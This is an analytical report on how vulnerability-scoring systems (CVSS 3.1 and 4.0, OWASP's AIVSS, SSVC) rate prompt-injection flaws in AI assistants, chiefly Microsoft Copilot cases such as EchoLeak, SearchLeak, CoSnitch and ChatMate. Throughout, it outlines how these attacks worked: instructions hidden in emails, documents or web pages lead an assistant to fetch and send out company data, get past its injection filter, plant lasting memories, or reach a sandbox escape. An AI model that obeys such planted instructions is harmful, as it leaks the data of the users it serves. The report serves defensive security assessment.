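EchoLeak fits Passive well because the employee asks an ordinary question and doesn't know that Copilot will read the attacker's email while answering it, much as a visitor doesn't know that an attacker has altered a web page. None is better if an assistant checks new mail and leaks data without anyone asking. Active is a natural choice if the user has to approve and send a draft containing the contracts. It also seems right for ChatMate, because the victim has to upload the attacker's document, although she doesn't know what it will do.

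CVSS 4.0 sorts vectors into groups before it calculates a score. For a network attack that needs no prior access, changing User Interaction from None to Passive moves the vector to a less severe group. Passive and Active fall in the same group, so choosing between them changes the score only slightly. Whether an ordinary question counts as interaction therefore still affects the score, even though raters no longer have to treat it like a deliberate click.

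FIRST also split the old complexity property in two. Attack Complexity now covers security measures the attacker has to get around, and a new property, Attack Requirements, covers other conditions that must be present. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and used an approved Microsoft service to avoid the browser's restrictions. If the attack would always have failed without those steps, FIRST's definition of High complexity seems to fit. But FIRST also tells raters to assume that the attacker knows the default defences, and to choose Low if the attacker can then succeed repeatedly, so the written definition could support either value.

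A vendor can attach supplemental properties that don't change the score. One records how much an attacker gains from a single attack, and FIRST's example contrasts a single email client with a central email server. An attack on one employee's assistant is closer to the email client, although it might be closer to the server if the employee has wide access. Another property, Automatable, records whether attackers can reliably automate an attack on many targets. According to GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA answered "yes" for EchoLeak to a question also called Automatable, which is part of a separate decision scheme.

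The supplemental property called Recovery records whether a system can restore its services after an attack, so it doesn't capture the difference between deleted and stolen files. If a stranger read a company's contracts without interrupting its mail service, the company would have nothing to restore.

Neither specification contains a rule or example for language models or AI agents. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, the working group that maintains the standard, helps companies adjust a published score for their own circumstances. It doesn't help vendors decide where an assistant ends and the systems it uses begin, so they have to apply the general definitions.

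### Where does the vulnerable system end?

Even with Scope retired, the rater still has to decide what belongs to the vulnerable system and what belongs to subsequent systems before dividing the losses between them. FIRST calls the unit that contains the flaw the "system of interest", a set of software with a coherent function and a coherent set of security policies. If one system works solely for another, the rater treats them as one. FIRST's example is a database used only by a smart speaker.

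A rater could treat Copilot and the company's data as one system because FIRST says that a product serving a purpose from the customer's point of view is a system. A customer may well think of Microsoft 365 as one product that includes mail, files and an assistant. However, the rule about systems that work solely for another system supports treating them as separate, since employees use the mailboxes without Copilot. The argument for one system is also weaker when a company buys an assistant from one supplier and connects it to mail from another.

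Developers of the wiki software XWiki faced a similar problem in *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum discussion about flaws in XWiki. They compared two of FIRST's examples. In one, a website flaw lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser, and FIRST counts the data read or changed in the browser as small losses in a subsequent system. The other is Spring4Shell, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a web server. FIRST treats the whole server as one system and records no immediate loss elsewhere, although the attacker could use the server to attack other systems.

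The mailbox assistant is more like the browser example. The stranger's instruction causes the assistant to fetch the contracts, so he doesn't have to take over a computer and then find another way into the file server. The loss of the contracts is a direct result of exploiting the flaw, and the rater should record it as a subsequent loss if the file server is a separate system. The Spring4Shell example is useful when an agent merely has a connection to another system and the attacker would need a further flaw to use it.

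EchoLeak's vector depends on this choice. The versions below differ only in the losses. They keep Microsoft's other values, including no user interaction, and all begin with `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`, where AT is the new property for attack requirements.

| Boundary | Rest of the vector | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot and its data are one system | `/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N` | The whole loss happens inside that system |
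| Copilot is separate, and the main loss belongs to the mail and files | `/VC:L/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N` | Copilot loses some of the conversation, and the other systems lose sensitive data |
| Copilot is separate, and both lose sensitive data | `/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N` | Copilot's input contains copies of the sensitive data |

The last version arises because Copilot copies mail and documents into the model's input before the data leaves. FIRST rates the confidentiality of information "managed by the system", and Copilot arguably manages a contract in the model's input, even though the original is on a file server. A rater could record a loss of confidentiality in Copilot, the file service or both, because FIRST's definition doesn't specify how to treat temporary copies.

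To turn such vectors into scores, FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups and asked experts to compare examples from the groups. The results became a lookup table with one score for each group. A calculator finds the vector's group, looks up the group's score, and subtracts a small amount if the vector is milder than the most severe one in the group.

A vector's group depends on six categories, each with two or three levels, where 0 is the most severe. These versions of EchoLeak differ in only three categories. One covers losses in the vulnerable system, and another covers losses in subsequent systems. The third combines losses in the vulnerable system with how much the company needs to protect that kind of information. CVSS assumes this need is high unless someone states otherwise. The levels below follow from FIRST's definitions, and the last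 row adds an injection that only alters the reply.

| Version | Losses in the vulnerable system | Losses in subsequent systems | Vulnerable losses combined with the need for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Copilot separate, main loss elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Copilot separate, serious loss in both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered reply only | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Moving the main loss from the vulnerable system to a subsequent system makes the vector less severe in two categories and more severe in one. This suggests a lower score but doesn't prove it, because a step in one category may not change the score as much as a step in another, and the exact scores come from FIRST's lookup table. Recording a serious loss in both systems suggests a higher score, because the vector is more severe in one category and the same in the others than when only one system has a serious loss.

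The same judgement can raise a score in CVSS 3.1 and lower it in CVSS 4.0. In version 3.1, a rater who considers the mail and files separate from Copilot sets Scope to Changed, which raises Microsoft's EchoLeak score from 8.2 to 9.3. In version 4.0, the same rater would probably lower the score by recording the main loss under the mail and files, unless they also recorded a serious loss in Copilot. A company that used both versions could wrongly conclude that an assistant's flaw had become less serious when only the scoring method had changed.

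CVSS 4.0 scores altering an assistant's reply below using the assistant to take data from another system, wherever the rater draws the boundary. Compared with the version of the theft that puts the main loss in the mail and files, an altered reply has less severe subsequent losses and is the same in the other categories.

The public record for EchoLeak has no CVSS 4.0 score, and INCIBE's field for one reads "Pending analysis". Microsoft published the flaw in June 2025 with only a CVSS 3.1 score, although its own security software had begun giving priority to CVSS 4.0 scores for newly published flaws by March (Fisher, 2025, *Supporting CVSS V4 score for CVE for Enhanced Vulnerability Assessment*).

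## What do scoring systems made for AI agents add?

CVSS has no rules for language models, so raters have to fit an assistant into definitions that FIRST wrote for ordinary software. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to fill this gap. The rater starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount that depends on what the agent can do. The calculation is simple, but it pushes most scores towards the top of the scale. There also seems to be no independent test of the current formula.

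### The case for a separate score

Huang (2026) announced the current draft, version 0.8, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, a blog post from November 2025, said version 1.0 was expected during 2026. However, no version after 0.8 appears to have come out, and *AI Security*, a guide from the security vendor Spektion, describes the 0.8 formula.

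OWASP argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent than in an ordinary application, because an agent can plan, use tools and remember, while an ordinary application's permissions limit the damage. Its example is a SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. OWASP considers this flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. For the agent, it would raise the rating from High to Critical.

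The example isn't fully convincing, because an attacker who can already read the whole database through the reporting tool doesn't need an agent to email it to him. An agent makes more difference when the attacker couldn't otherwise reach the data or get it out, as with the stranger who emails the mailbox assistant.

OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores as a starting point for AIVSS, because version 3.1 records losses in other systems differently. Both published scores for EchoLeak, the best-known attack of this kind, are in version 3.1, so they don't qualify. To score EchoLeak with AIVSS, someone would first have to decide whether the company's mail is part of Copilot or a separate system.

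### The ten factors

The rater scores each of ten characteristics of the agent as 0 if absent, 0.5 if present but limited, and 1 if fully present. The last column below is an illustrative rating of the office worker's mailbox assistant.

| Factor | What earns a 0 | What earns a 1 | Mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts without approval in live or critical systems | 1 (sends email without asking) |
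| Tools | No tools, or read-only ones | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services | 0.5 (can write, but has only three tools) |
| Natural language | It takes only structured inputs | Ordinary language drives its plans and tool calls | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 (mail and files shape what it does) |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same action | Its actions vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1 |
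| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 (remembers within a session) |
| Identity | It has one fixed identity | It can take on other roles while running | 0 (always acts as the office worker) |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

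The assistant's factor sum is 6.0. Another rater might give tools a 1, because the assistant can email anyone, or give context only 0.5.

The list has no factor for whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a study of agent skills, does rate irreversibility. It also rates how much more dangerous a skill becomes when combined with others, such as when one skill reads private data and another sends it out. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), skills in the data-exposure category scored low on CVSS 4.0, averaging 1.84 out of 10, but averaged 1.80 out of 3 for the danger they added in combination. One weakness of those ratings is that a language model acted as the judge.

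### From the factors to a score

AIVSS uses two formulas:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- Score = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first formula raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10, and raises it further the more agentic the system is. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default and keeps it close to 1.00 because an attacker can often reuse a demonstrated injection by copying a few sentences.

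The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, which must be validated and enforceable in real use. The default is 1.00. The rater rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity using the same bands as CVSS, where High starts at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

In OWASP's first worked example, tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that anyone can reach from the internet, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS base score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0.

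1. The gap is 10 − 9.4 = 0.6.
2. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.5238.
3. With no mitigation, the score is 9.4 + 0.5238 = 9.9238, which rounds to 9.9.

Suppose a rater gives the mailbox assistant's contract-stealing flaw a base score of 6.9, the top of the Medium band. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 1.8042, which raises the score to 8.7, or High. Partial mitigation would lower it to 7.2 and strong mitigation to 5.8.

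### What do the scores still distinguish?

OWASP works through one example for each of the ten main risks on its list. In every example, it uses the 0.97 multiplier and assumes no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS 4.0 base | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4, Critical | 9.0 | 9.9, Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7, High | 8.0 | 9.7, Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1, High | 8.0 | 9.4, Critical |
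| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4, Critical | 9.5 | 10.0, Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4, High | 7.5 | 9.3, Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8, Medium | 7.5 | 8.9, High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9, Medium | 7.5 | 9.2, Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3, Critical | 6.5 | 9.7, Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3, Medium | 6.5 | 8.3, High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1, Low | 6.5 | 7.1, High |

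CVSS places the ten examples in four severity levels, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The first eight examples have base scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and final scores between 8.9 and 10.0.

OWASP describes the scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them, and tells users to prioritise by severity band. A 9.4 and a 9.7 should get the same priority, but a 6.8 and a 7.2 should not. This is sensible advice for a score built from rough judgements, but it makes the crowding near the top worse, because a team that followed it would treat seven of the ten risks as equally urgent. Those seven include a software library that gives an attacker control of the whole machine (9.7) and a deepfake used to extort a chief executive (9.3).

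AIVSS hardly changes the order of OWASP's own examples either. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and both are Critical afterwards. The order is stable because every example involves a highly agentic system, with a factor sum of at least 6.5. OWASP nevertheless says that the uplift can significantly reshuffle a list of flaws and that teams should work from the AIVSS ranking instead of the CVSS one. AIVSS would add something at a company with both simple and powerful agents, where the ranking would change more. For example, a flaw with a base score of 5.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 9.0 scores 9.4, while a flaw with a base score of 8.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 2.0 scores only 8.4.

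Within a single agent, the scoring system mostly brings flaws' scores closer together. The mailbox assistant's factors raise each flaw's score by 58 percent of the gap between its base score and 10, which shrinks the difference between any two flaws by 58 percent. A flaw with a base of 3.0 would score 7.1 and one with a base of 7.0 would score 8.7, both High. In an agent with a 1 for all ten factors, even the most trivial flaw would score at least 9.7. The published procedure doesn't make an exception for a base of zero, so a flaw in the mailbox assistant that harmed nothing would score 5.8.

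### A wrong answer can now be High

Of the ten examples, goal manipulation is the closest to an attack that only alters a reply. An attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. The rater records small losses of confidentiality and integrity and scores the tools factor 0. The attack scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS, even though the assistant does nothing outside the conversation. Microsoft's table assigns no severity to an attack that only influences output.

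That High rating depends on half a point. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state", but the rubric reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets 0.5, which would make the score 6.7, or Medium. Another doubtful choice lowers the CVSS base score. The example counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as active user interaction, whereas FIRST counts only people other than the attacker.

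It is reasonable for AIVSS to take wrong answers seriously, since a false bank account number can do more harm than a leak of trivial information. But the factor sum reflects characteristics of the assistant, such as its memory, opacity and use of language, rather than the harm a wrong answer does. The sum would be the same for a false payment instruction and a bad restaurant recommendation. Only the CVSS base accounts for the size of the harm, and the formula reduces the base's influence.

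### Does tool access count twice?

In CVSS 4.0, raters already record losses in any system harmed through the vulnerable one. OWASP tells raters to judge those losses by everything the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. They then score the breadth and power of the tools again as one factor, and the links to other agents again as another. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools explains both the high losses in other systems and the score of 1 on the tools factor.

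The same access therefore counts twice, though this usually has little effect on the score. A full point on one factor adds 0.097 times the gap between the base score and 10, which is about 0.3 for a flaw with a base of 6.9. In the tool-misuse example, changing the tools factor from 1 to 0 leaves the score at 9.9. Other factors also overlap with CVSS. An assistant that sends email without asking gets a 1 for autonomy, and its flaw may already have a higher base because the attack needs no user action. A few such overlaps could move a flaw into a higher severity band.

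The rubric for tools is based on how many powerful systems the agent can control, which is mostly a matter of damage. It therefore doesn't fit very well with one possible defence of the overlap, that CVSS measures the damage and the factors measure how easily an agent turns a flaw into damage. The examples also differ in what they rate. For identity impersonation, the factors describe the attacker's deepfake system, not an agent belonging to the victim.

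Equal weights are harder to justify. OWASP gives no evidence that a point for memory is worth the same as a point for autonomy, and one of its tables lists different factors as most important for different risks. For tool misuse, the table lists autonomy, tools and natural language. The formula still gives all ten factors the same weight for every risk.

Adding up the factors also doesn't account for how they depend on each other. Data theft requires all three of Willison's conditions, so removing any one of them stops it. In AIVSS, giving the mailbox assistant a 0 for tools lowers its score only from 8.7 to 8.6. A careful rater would also lower the CVSS base, since an assistant with no tools can't send out the contracts, but then the CVSS score reflects the improvement rather than the factors AIVSS adds to it.

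OWASP draws a useful lesson from large uplifts. If a flaw has a low base score and a high final score, the main problem is how the company has deployed the agent, and the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before it works on a patch. This advice suits prompt injection, which nobody knows how to patch completely. The document goes too far in claiming that patching without such restrictions will not materially reduce the risk, because a patch that removes a flaw leaves nothing to exploit. The claim is true of the formula, which would still give the goal-manipulation assistant 6.3 if its base score were zero.

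### When mitigation takes the score below CVSS

With strong mitigation, the mailbox assistant scores 5.8, below its CVSS base score of 6.9. OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor" and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities. The final score can fall below that floor because the mitigation factor multiplies both the base score and the uplift. If it multiplied only the uplift, the assistant would score 8.1.

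The choice of mitigation level can also outweigh all the other factors in the score. With strong mitigation, the maximum score is 6.7, so no flaw can be rated High or Critical. The tool-misuse flaw would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, even though it lets an attacker take over internal systems. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical.

An AIVSS score below the CVSS base score can be reasonable, because the flaw poses less risk to a company with good defences. OWASP warns that the two scores are not directly comparable, though using the same four severity bands for both encourages people to compare them.

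OWASP says 0.67 is a provisional figure that the project agreed on and intends to adjust as companies report how well their defences work. OWASP chose a minimum well above zero because tested defences can't cover every way an agent might behave. That is a good reason to keep some of the risk in the score, but it doesn't explain why strong defences should remove a third of it rather than a tenth or a half.

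### Has anyone tested AIVSS?

OWASP says that version 0.8 of AIVSS took in more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, and the review board includes people from NIST, Anthropic, Stanford and Harvard. This review doesn't show that flaws with higher scores do more harm, or that experts would rank flaws in the same order. FIRST fitted the CVSS formulas to expert judgements about severity, but the AIVSS document doesn't report a comparable exercise for its factors or weights.

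The closest thing to an outside test used the older version, AIVSS 0.5. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) studied a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. One rater scored 48 threats. Eight people from universities and industry then each independently rated some of 25 selected threats. They filled in the CVSS properties and the ten factors but did not calculate scores. The researchers worked out the severity bands from these answers, and 111 of the 120 ratings fell in the same band as the first rater's.

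This suggests that trained people can apply the method consistently. It doesn't show that the bands are right, since eight people can agree on a poor measure. The formula may also have helped them agree. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum, so a one-point disagreement in CVSS moved the result by only about half a point.

OWASP has since replaced the average with the uplift, which makes a large difference to the scores. The table applies both formulas to the same ratings, with a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. The ratings and version 0.5 scores in the second and third rows come from Aviv and colleagues. The version 0.8 scores in those two rows, and the version 0.5 scores in the other rows, are calculated here from the formulas.

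| Flaw | CVSS base | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox assistant sends out contracts | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.3, Medium | 8.7, High |
| Planted text changes what a shopping agent gets authority to buy | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
| An agent reuses an old payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.9, High | 9.9, Critical |

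The comparison assumes that the factor sums carry over, which is only roughly true because version 0.8 has a natural-language factor where version 0.5 had one for planning. Even so, the reused payment authorisation goes from Medium to Critical although neither the flaw nor the agent has changed. The old formula had an obvious fault, because a serious flaw could score far below its CVSS base if the agent had few agentic features. The new formula fixes this for agents without mitigation, but produces the crowding of scores near 10. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should state the version.

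### SSVC, which gives an action

OWASP is also working on a method that avoids the arithmetic by using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree for choosing what to do about a flaw. The rater answers a few multiple-choice questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how badly a compromise would affect the organisation. Each combination of answers leads to an action. In the US agency CISA's version, the four outcomes range from tracking the flaw and repairing it in the normal update cycle to acting as soon as possible. CISA was answering one of these questions when it said that attackers could automate EchoLeak.

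With SSVC, a company that runs the mailbox assistant on its sales staff's mail would probably choose an urgent repair, and a company that is only testing it on invented documents would choose a routine repair. They would choose differently because they would give different answers to the question about impact. If criminals began using the flaw, the first company would change one answer and look up the new action.

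CERT/CC has drafted a decision table for AIVSS. Its inputs include the state of exploitation and an "Agentic Impact Level", which CERT/CC recommends working out from several smaller tables. In one of the draft's questions, the answer is "Critical" only if a compromise would threaten the whole organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure. The stolen contracts would rarely qualify, but a compromised agent at a water treatment plant might well do so.

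SSVC's decision table suits rough judgements better than a formula does. OWASP forbids averaging AIVSS scores across flaws because they are only ordinal, but the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that are no more exact. A decision table needs no such arithmetic, and a security team that disagrees with an outcome can find and change the row that produced it. Someone still has to decide which answers lead to which action, so the table still depends on a judgement about how much each answer matters. Two companies may also reach different decisions about the same flaw, which makes SSVC a poor way for a vendor to tell all its customers how severe a flaw is. OWASP therefore wants companies to use it together with the AIVSS bands.

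An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already combines them. A company rates each of its AI systems on ten factors and then links known flaws to that system, whereas in the version 0.8 examples the factors are rated again for each flaw. The tool accepts scores from any version of CVSS, so a company could use it for EchoLeak today. It would have to choose between Microsoft's score of 9.3 and NVD's 7.5, and it would be mixing version 3.1 scores with the 4.0 scores that OWASP requires.

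## Do those who rate these attacks agree?

Raters agree more about the stolen data than about the overall score. For the seven published flaws below, every rater recorded a High loss of confidentiality, but the scores range from 5.3 to 9.3. The raters differ over how difficult the attack is, whether the victim has to take part, whether the harm reaches another system, and what the attacker gains besides data. Microsoft also changed its assessment of one flaw, and its severity labels don't always match its scores.

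### Seven published flaws

Six of the flaws are in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The seventh, CVE-2026-32193, is in a cloud service that runs containers, and Rubrik's researchers used it in their ChatMate attack. The vectors, all in CVSS 3.1, come from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), from Microsoft's advisory on CVE-2026-24301, and from copies of public records kept by GCVE (2025), STAR Labs and others. The table separates each vector's values for ease of attack from its values for Scope and losses.

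| Flaw | Ease of attack | What an attacker can do | Scope and losses | Score | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59252 | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` | Obtain information through Copilot in Word | `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N` | 9.3, Critical | Microsoft |
| CVE-2025-59272 | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` | Obtain information through Copilot | `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N` | 9.3, Critical | Not named |
| CVE-2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R` | Take data from Copilot and connected apps after one click | `S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H` | 8.8, High | Microsoft |
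| CVE-2026-32193 (part of ChatMate) | `AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N` | Run code outside a container | `S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H` | 8.8, High | NIST, according to Enginsight |
| CVE-2026-26133 | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R` | Alter summaries and obtain information | `S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N` | 7.1, High | Microsoft |
| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R` | Take email, calendar entries and files after one click | `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` | 6.5, Medium | Microsoft |
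| The same flaw | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` | The same | `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` | 7.5, High | NVD |
| CVE-2026-24299 | `AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R` | Obtain information through Copilot | `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` | 5.3, Medium | Microsoft |

Four decisions separate the lowest score from the highest. CVE-2026-24299 scores 5.3 partly because Microsoft considered it difficult to exploit. If its attack complexity were Low, it would score 6.5, which is Microsoft's score for SearchLeak. If the attack also required no action from the user, it would score 7.5, which is NVD's score for SearchLeak. Changing Scope from Unchanged to Changed raises the score to 8.6, and adding a small loss of integrity raises it to 9.3, the score of CVE-2025-59252. The confidentiality loss is High in all five scores.

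Outsiders can't easily check these decisions, because Microsoft describes each Copilot flaw in a single sentence. Most descriptions mention only "command injection" and don't explain how the attacker's text reached the model, so some of the six flaws may not involve an instruction planted in an email or file.

### From Medium to Critical in six weeks

Microsoft published CVE-2025-59252 on 9 October 2025 as a spoofing flaw, which lets an attacker pass something off as genuine. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) lists the original score as 6.5. According to the change history in *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), Microsoft replaced the vector on 22 November. It now judged that the attack needed no user interaction (adding 1.0 points), affected another security authority (1.1) and caused a small loss of integrity (0.7), which raised the score to 9.3.

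The history doesn't include a reason for the score change. Microsoft may have learned more about the attack or corrected a mistake. The original entry was odd because its vector recorded a loss of confidentiality but not of integrity, which suits data theft better than spoofing. Microsoft changed the description to information disclosure on 11 December, almost three weeks after changing the score.

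The US cybersecurity agency CISA had already revised its own view. On 10 October it rated the flaw's technical impact as partial, but GCVE's copy of the record includes a decision from 18 October that rates it as total. In that decision CISA also said attackers could not automate the attack. It had said they could automate EchoLeak, to which Microsoft gave the same CVSS vector. Either the two attacks differ in a way that CVSS doesn't capture, or CISA's analysts judged similar attacks differently.

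Tenable's *CVE-2025-59272* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw from the same day as allowing an attacker to disclose information "locally", but the vector lists the Attack Vector as Network. If the description were right, changing that one word to Local would lower the score from 9.3 to 7.9.

### Does SearchLeak need a click?

Microsoft and NVD disagree about only one property of SearchLeak, User Interaction, which Microsoft rated Required and NVD rated None. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026), the victim had to click a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, after which the attack needed no further action. Clicking an attacker's link is clearly user interaction under FIRST's definition, so Microsoft's value is better supported.

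The timing may explain NVD's choice. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that NVD added its score on 8 June, a week before the press reported the details of the attack. Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't mention a click. NVD's analysts could see that Microsoft had chosen Required but may have had no independent way to confirm it.

More information would probably have settled the disagreement over SearchLeak, but EchoLeak's raters would still have had to decide whether Copilot and a company's mail share a security authority.

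NVD has also become less likely to provide a second score since NIST changed its policy in April 2026. SearchLeak received one in June anyway, but CoSnitch, published on 18 August, was still awaiting analysis in OpenCVE's copy of its record, *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

### Microsoft's labels and Microsoft's scores

Other flaws besides CVE-2026-24299 have labels that don't fit Microsoft's AI severity scale. Four of the flaws in the table require user interaction according to Microsoft's own vectors, so they should be Important at most. Microsoft labelled only one of them Important.

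| Flaw | Microsoft's CVSS score | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24299 | 5.3, Medium | Critical |
| SearchLeak | 6.5, Medium | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26133 | 7.1, High | Important |
| CoSnitch | 8.8, High | Critical |

A security team that sorted these flaws by label instead of score would put the 5.3 above the 7.1. The label and the score can reasonably differ because they measure different things, but that doesn't explain why three one-click attacks are in the top level of the AI scale, where user interaction is a major factor.

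Microsoft may not have used the AI scale for those three. Its advisory on CoSnitch links the Critical label to the company's general rating system for security updates, though this is weak evidence because the link could be standard in every advisory. The descriptions also suggest a different scale. Microsoft calls CVE-2026-26133 "AI command injection", as it did EchoLeak, but calls the other three "command injection". If it applies the AI scale only to flaws it describes as "AI command injection", all the labels make sense, but customers would be unable to tell which scale was used for a given label.

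### Injection or ordinary bug?

The 8.8 score for CVE-2026-32193 covers only part of the ChatMate attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32193* (2026) describes a path traversal in Azure Kubernetes Service that lets "an authorized attacker" run code locally. The vector in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-32193* also assumes an attacker who is already on the system with some privileges, and an attack that requires no action by another user.

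The ChatMate attacker started with only a document containing hidden instructions, which he needed the victim to upload. Forkast lists the path traversal as a late stage, after the injection had got past Copilot's safety filter and the attacker had gained more privileges inside the sandbox. Rubrik Zero Labs nevertheless applies the CVE and its severity score of 8.8 to the full route from the sandbox to the victim's Microsoft 365 data.

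A score for the whole chain would use different values. A rater might treat the document as a network attack that needs no privileges but requires user interaction, with Scope Changed. FIRST's formula then gives 7.4 if the rater counts only the data theft that Rubrik demonstrated, and 9.6 if the rater also counts full control of the machine under the sandbox. The published 8.8 falls between these scores only by coincidence.

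There is a good case for scoring the path traversal separately, because Microsoft could repair it completely and it might have endangered other users of the container service who had never used Copilot. But the repair leaves the injection in place and without its own score. A reader who saw only the CVE would learn that Microsoft had fixed a container bug and might not realise that the attacker had reached it through an AI assistant.

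The security website infosecge describes two similar flaws from 2026 in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. In CVE-2026-26030, a filter meant to block dangerous code let some through, and the developers replaced its list of forbidden constructs with a short list of permitted ones. In CVE-2026-25592, a wrongly configured plugin let an agent's code escape its sandbox. Developers can fix both without making the model better at resisting planted instructions, so a severity score for either measures a flaw in ordinary code that an injection can reach.

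CoSnitch has the opposite problem, because one CVE covers several flaws. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself*, researchers at Varonis combined three weaknesses. Clicking a link could make Copilot immediately run an attacker's prompt, which could then take data from the conversation and connected services such as Gmail. Separately, a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

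Microsoft lists the impact of CoSnitch as information disclosure, but its vector also records High losses of integrity and availability. With the confidentiality loss alone, the score would be 6.5, the same as SearchLeak's. The planted memories are a good reason to record an integrity loss, and a High loss could raise the score to 8.1. The remaining 0.7 points come from availability, but TechRadar's account doesn't suggest that the attacker could put Copilot out of service.

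### Two general methods, 52 threats

Severity ratings of published CVEs can differ because the raters differ, because their methods differ, or both. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) kept the raters the same in *LLM in the Middle*. They reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, then rated 52 threats to systems built on language models with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating. The OWASP Risk Rating is a general method for software, separate from AIVSS.

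For each threat, they imagined a particular attack on a system vulnerable to it. They considered only the technical damage, not the effect on a business. The OWASP method asks for twelve ratings from 0 to 9. Eight concern likelihood, such as the attacker's skill and motive, and four concern impact. The rater averages each group, sorts both averages into low, medium or high, and looks up the severity for that combination.

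OWASP's method and CVSS gave the same severity level for 29 of the 52 threats. OWASP's level was higher for 17 and lower for 6. The levels were two steps apart for 4 threats. Under OWASP's method, 6 threats were Critical, compared with none under CVSS.

None of the threats scored Critical under CVSS, partly because Moia and colleagues rated Attack Complexity as High for 41 of the 52. Microsoft chose High for only one of the Copilot flaws in the table above. If Moia and colleagues had chosen Low throughout, three of the threats would have scored above 9.0. Their scores may therefore look mild because they considered the attacks difficult, not because CVSS can't give a high score to an attack on a language model.

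Moia and colleagues multiplied the OWASP likelihood and impact averages to see how the threats were spread. One threat with a product of 33.1 was rated Medium, while another with 24.4 was rated High. This happens because a small change can move an average into the next band. Two threats in the study had the same impact average, 3.3, but the one with a likelihood of 5.9 was rated Medium and the one with 6.4 was rated High, although CVSS gave both 7.6.

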